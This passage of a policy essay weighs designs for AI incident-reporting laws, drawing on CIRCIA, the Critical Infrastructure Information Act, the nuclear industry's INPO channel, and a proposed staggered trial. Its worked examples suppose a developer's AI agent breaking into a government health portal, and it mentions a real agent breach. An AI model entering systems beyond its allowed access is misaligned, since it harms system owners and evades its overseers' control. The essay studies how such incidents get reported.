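A law can reduce that risk without keeping the incident secret. It can bar plaintiffs from using a developer's report to the regulator but still let them prove the same facts from the developer's logs. Congress has already passed such a law for reports of cyberattacks.

### Protecting the report but not the facts

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Congress passed in 2022, will require companies in sectors such as energy and water to tell the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) about a serious incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it occurred. The U.S. Code's *Information shared with or provided to the Federal Government* bars anyone from using such a report as evidence or demanding it in a lawsuit. The ban also covers drafts and other documents created solely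 to prepare the report, but not server logs, emails or engineers' notes, so a plaintiff's lawyers can still get whatever they could have got if the company had never reported.

Governments may not use what they learn solely from a report to regulate the company that sent it or take enforcement action against it. They may use reports to write rules for a whole industry and to prosecute crimes arising from the incident. The criminal in an ordinary cyberattack is an outsider, but when a developer's own agent breaks into a system, the suspect may be the company that filed the report. A law for AI therefore couldn't simply copy the exception for prosecutions.

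No company has yet had to file a report under CIRCIA. CISA proposed detailed rules in April 2024, missed an October 2025 deadline to finish them, and sent the final version to the White House on 1 October 2026. The rule was still pending there on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). The law is therefore an example of how to draft such a protection, but there is no evidence yet on whether it makes reports more complete.

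A company can lose some of CIRCIA's protection by staying silent. If CISA suspects that a company has failed to report, CISA asks for the information, and PolicyRisk's *Noncompliance with Required Reporting* (2026) explains that an answer at this stage gets the same protection as a normal report. If CISA has no adequate answer after 72 hours, it can issue a subpoena and may pass the subpoenaed information to prosecutors and regulators to use against the company. FindLaw's *Noncompliance with required reporting* adds that CISA must publish how many requests and subpoenas it issues each year. The protection terms are generous, since a company can wait until CISA asks and still be protected. An AI law could instead end the protection when the reporting deadline passes.

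The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 covers information that companies volunteer about the security of systems such as power grids, and CISA can already apply it to voluntary incident reports. To deal with false reports, the act protects information in civil suits only if the company submitted it in good faith. If so, nobody may use it directly in a suit without the company's consent, as the act stands in the U.S. Code (2024). An official who leaks the information faces up to a year in prison and loses their job.

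### Warnings and delays

Both laws let officials warn people before anyone has settled who was at fault. Under CIRCIA, CISA must review each report immediately and, where it can, quickly share anonymised signs of the attack and defences against it. The 2002 act allows warnings to companies, other governments or the public, provided officials hide the source.

An anonymous warning works when the recipient needs to know what an attack looks like but not who suffered it first. It works less well when an AI agent has entered someone's server, because the owner needs to know that it was their server and will want the developer's help tracing what the agent did. The developer should therefore have to tell the owner directly. American health privacy rules similarly require a hospital to tell patients within 60 days of discovering a breach that exposed their records, though an intrusion that exposed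 no patient records may not trigger that duty.

Other developers can learn from an anonymised summary if it describes the failure and the fix in enough detail. California's yearly totals under SB 53 probably won't include that much detail. Because there are so few developers, readers may guess whose failure it was, so withholding the name can't be the only protection.

Delaying publication protects people from attackers who would exploit a flaw before its owner repaired it. CIRCIA requires CISA's director to write principles on when and how to share information about vulnerabilities. For AI incidents, the agency could publish once the affected owner had made the repair, or on a fixed date if the owner never did. Delay offers much less protection against lawsuits, because plaintiffs often have years to sue. The US government keeps individual census answers secret for 72 years, which works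 for historians but would be too long to be useful for AI safety.

### The nuclear industry's private channel

American nuclear plants report through two channels, one confidential and one public. Utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in response to the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. INPO collects candid comments from plant employees, analyses what went wrong and sends confidential reports to its members. It also gives these reports to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), on condition that the NRC doesn't release them. Plants must separately report events such as shutdowns to the NRC, which makes those reports public. The public can therefore read about much of what happened at a plant, but not INPO's analysis of it.

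In 1984 a campaign group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, asked the NRC for INPO's reports. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992), the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit ruled seven to four that the NRC could withhold them. The majority reasoned that the government's concern is reliability when companies are required to provide information, and continued access when they volunteer it. It held that the government could withhold volunteered commercial information if the provider would not normally publish it.

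The majority in Critical Mass called it "a matter of common sense" that breaking a confidence would jeopardise future cooperation. Three judges of the same court had earlier asked for testimony from ordinary plant employees on whether confidentiality affected their willingness to talk to INPO. The full court threw out that ruling and adopted a general rule that didn't depend on the answer. The case is therefore good evidence of how judges weigh secrecy against cooperation, but it provides almost no evidence on whether confidentiality makes people more candid.

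The campaigners also warned that regulators and industry could agree to make reporting voluntary in order to keep information from the public. They alleged that the NRC had planned much wider compulsory reporting until INPO offered to run a voluntary system. The majority saw no reason to interfere with the NRC's choice. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, later a Supreme Court justice, noted in dissent that the NRC admitted it could require the same reports. She also objected that a company could make a whole category of information confidential just by withholding it for long enough.

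The Supreme Court replaced this test in 2019. Commercial information, whether required or volunteered, now counts as confidential at least if the company keeps it private and the government has given some assurance of secrecy. The Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* advises that information loses this status if the agency tells companies in advance that it will publish the information. An AI reporting form could therefore mark which answers the agency will release, so developers would know before they write them.

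GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) gives a fairly reassuring account of how the two channels worked together. NRC inspectors had to read INPO's evaluations of each plant but could not take copies or base enforcement on them. They also had to check that the plant had told the NRC about every significant safety problem the evaluation identified. GAO found no evidence that the NRC was substituting INPO's evaluations for its own inspections.

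But the private channel reduced what the public learned. In about 12 cases over two years, the NRC decided not to publish a safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry. The NRC issued about 90 notices a year, so it withheld roughly one in 16 of those it would otherwise have published. One of the unpublished notices would have described relief valves that staff at three plants had set incorrectly. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices regardless of whether INPO had already issued a warning.

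### One break-in under four regimes

Suppose a developer's agent enters a government health portal on 1 March and takes no records, unlike the agent in the real Medicare breach. The developer finds out on 8 March. The table shows what would happen under four regimes, using deadlines from existing laws where possible.

| Regime | What the developer reports | Who learns of it, and when | What can follow |
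|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics only | One intrusion, on a confidential quarterly form | Statisticians in April; the public sees a total in summer, if the agency can publish one | No penalty based on the form; nobody warns the portal's owner |
| Protected safety reporting | A full account by 18 March, ten days after discovery | An independent body in March; other developers get an anonymised version weeks later | Other developers fix the same weakness; the regulator waives any penalty |
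| Full publication | A named report by 11 March, 72 hours after discovery | Everyone at once, including the portal's owner and attackers | Repairs, lawsuits, enforcement and press coverage |
| Two channels | A notice to the portal's owner by 9 March and to the regulator by 11 March; a protected account of the causes by 7 April | The owner and regulator in March; other developers in spring; the public after the repair, or by 9 June at the latest | Repairs, and enforcement based on the notice and logs but not on the protected account |

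The second row assumes that lawmakers would be more forgiving than aviation's system, which sends reports of possible crimes to prosecutors. Even then, the portal's owner might receive only a general warning. Full publication informs the owner quickly but reveals the weakness to attackers the same day. It would also give the developer's lawyers a strong reason to keep the report short.

The two-channel design separates what happened from why it happened. The notice covers which system the agent entered, when, how it got in and whether it took anything. The protected account covers which safeguard failed, what staff had noticed beforehand and what they would now do differently. An independent body receives the protected account and removes names before sharing the lessons, as NASA does with pilots' reports.

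One reason to divide the report this way is that, in the earlier model of a developer's choice, secrecy benefits the developer most when a fact is unlikely to come out otherwise. For example, the owner of a portal may find signs of an intrusion in its own logs, but only the developer's staff know that they ignored a warning.

The victim of an intrusion may not notice it if nothing was taken, and a protected second channel won't make the developer send the first notice. Audits and penalties have to do that. The Frontier Model Forum argues that broad reporting duties produce so many reports that they hide the serious ones, so it would probably prefer to leave such a case to voluntary sharing. That is a reasonable objection to sending every anomaly to a regulator, but it doesn't apply to telling a system's owner that somebody else's agent has been inside it.

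### A usage total and a dangerous capability

Suppose a developer reports how many hours people spent coding with its model last quarter. Protected safety reporting adds little because the report contains no mistake that could be punished, and full publication would show rivals how the developer's business is doing. Statistics-only reporting fits best, if there are enough developers for the agency to publish a total without revealing any one developer's figure. A two-channel design would require a second form that adds no useful information.

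A report of a dangerous capability should be kept from the public until the danger is addressed, but officials should be free to act on it. Suppose tests three weeks before a release show that a model can write working attacks on common hospital software. A statistical agency might announce that one model had crossed a threshold only months later, after the release. Protected reporting could prompt other developers to test their own models, but if the protection included a ban on enforcement, officials couldn't use the report to delay the release. Publishing the full report would alert attackers before the software's makers had fixed the software.

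A two-channel law would require the developer to send the full results to a government agency immediately, under the developer's name. The agency could inspect the model, warn the software's makers, and use the results for safety enforcement without restriction. At release, the public would learn that the model had this capability and what safeguards the developer had added, and would get the technical details after the repairs. The protected channel would be useful mainly for staff who disagreed with the developer's own assessment.

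*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, by Noam Kolt and nine co-authors, similarly distinguishes between recipients. Under its proposal, developers would report usage trends only to governments, but would also share incidents and evidence of dangerous capabilities with other developers and independent experts. A developer would receive other companies' reports only if it contributed its own. This gives companies a reason to join, although a company could contribute trivial reports and still receive everyone else's.

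### What the combined design costs

With two channels, a company has to file two reports. A cyber incident at a utility can already require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definitions, as Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026) describes. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting CIRCIA's rule into existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). A single report that several agencies accept would reduce paperwork, but the company may lose protection, because CIRCIA lifts its ban on regulatory use when a regulator accepts the CISA report in place of its own. An AI law could avoid this with a single form in two parts, each with its own rules on use.

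Developers and plaintiffs would also argue about which documents belong in which channel. CIRCIA protects documents a company created for the "sole purpose" of reporting. An engineer's analysis that also helps colleagues repair the system has a second purpose, so a plaintiff could demand it. Lawyers might then tell engineers to write the analysis only for the protected body, and the colleagues who needed it might never see it. Some facts also belong in both parts of the report. If a manager switched off a monitor two days before the break-in, that is part of both what happened and why. A rule that puts facts in the notice whenever it is unclear where they belong would settle most disputes, but it would make developers somewhat less candid.

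The most serious risk is that developers and regulators would be tempted to put everything in the protected channel. Developers would gain secrecy, and a busy regulator would gain cooperation, as the campaigners in the Critical Mass case feared. The 2002 act has a useful safeguard against this: volunteering information under it never counts as compliance with another duty to report. Inspectors could also compare the two channels, as the NRC's did, and the protected body could publish how many accounts it received. If it had 40 accounts of break-ins and the regulator had five notices, that would suggest developers were not telling the regulator about every break-in.

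A second office would also give hackers another target. *Beyond Predictable Paths* warns of leaks from incident reports and of attacks on the reporting systems themselves.

### A trial

A government could test the protected channel by giving every developer the same duty to report and the same audits, but legally protecting the account of causes for only some of them. With six frontier developers, randomly protecting three would be a weak test. There are 20 ways to choose the three, so even if every protected developer reported more fully than every unprotected one, chance alone would produce that result one time in 20.

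A staggered start would do better. Nobody would have protection in the first quarter, and then one developer, chosen by lot, would gain it each quarter until all six had it. There are 6! = 720 possible orders, so luck would be a much less likely explanation if each developer's reports improved just as it gained protection. Protection should depend on when the incident happened, not on when the developer reports it. Otherwise a developer due to gain protection in April would delay reporting its March incidents until then.

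The trial would also need a count of incidents that didn't come from the developers' reports. Auditors could search the developers' logs for one list, and victims and outside researchers could supply another. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recommends letting the public and journalists report incidents alongside companies, which would help with the second list. Suppose the auditors find 40 incidents and outsiders find 30, with 12 on both lists. The auditors found 12 of the outsiders' 30, or 40%. If they found the same share of all incidents, the total is about

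40 × 30 / 12 = 100

The true number of incidents is probably higher, because conspicuous incidents are more likely to appear on both lists. The two lists together contain 58 different incidents. The trial's main result would be the share of these 58 that developers reported before anyone asked, along with how quickly they reported them and how well their accounts matched the logs. The trial should also record how many incidents developers found on their own, in case protection changed how hard they looked.

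The logs would have to last for the whole 21-month trial. *Beyond Predictable Paths* notes that EU law requires companies to keep logs for at least six months, and warns that some slow attacks may take longer than that to notice.

The developers might report more carefully during the trial than afterwards, because they would know that researchers were watching and that good results could earn them permanent protection. The audits should therefore continue after the trial ends. A separate trial among the hundreds of companies that use AI agents would give more precise results. Suppose auditors and outsiders identified 100 incidents in each of two randomly chosen groups of companies, and the companies reported 45% of them with protection and 30% without. The difference would be about twice its standard error, which is just enough to be statistically significant by the usual standard if the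 incidents were independent of one another. But a bank that rents an agent has less to hide than the company that built it, so the result might not hold for frontier developers.
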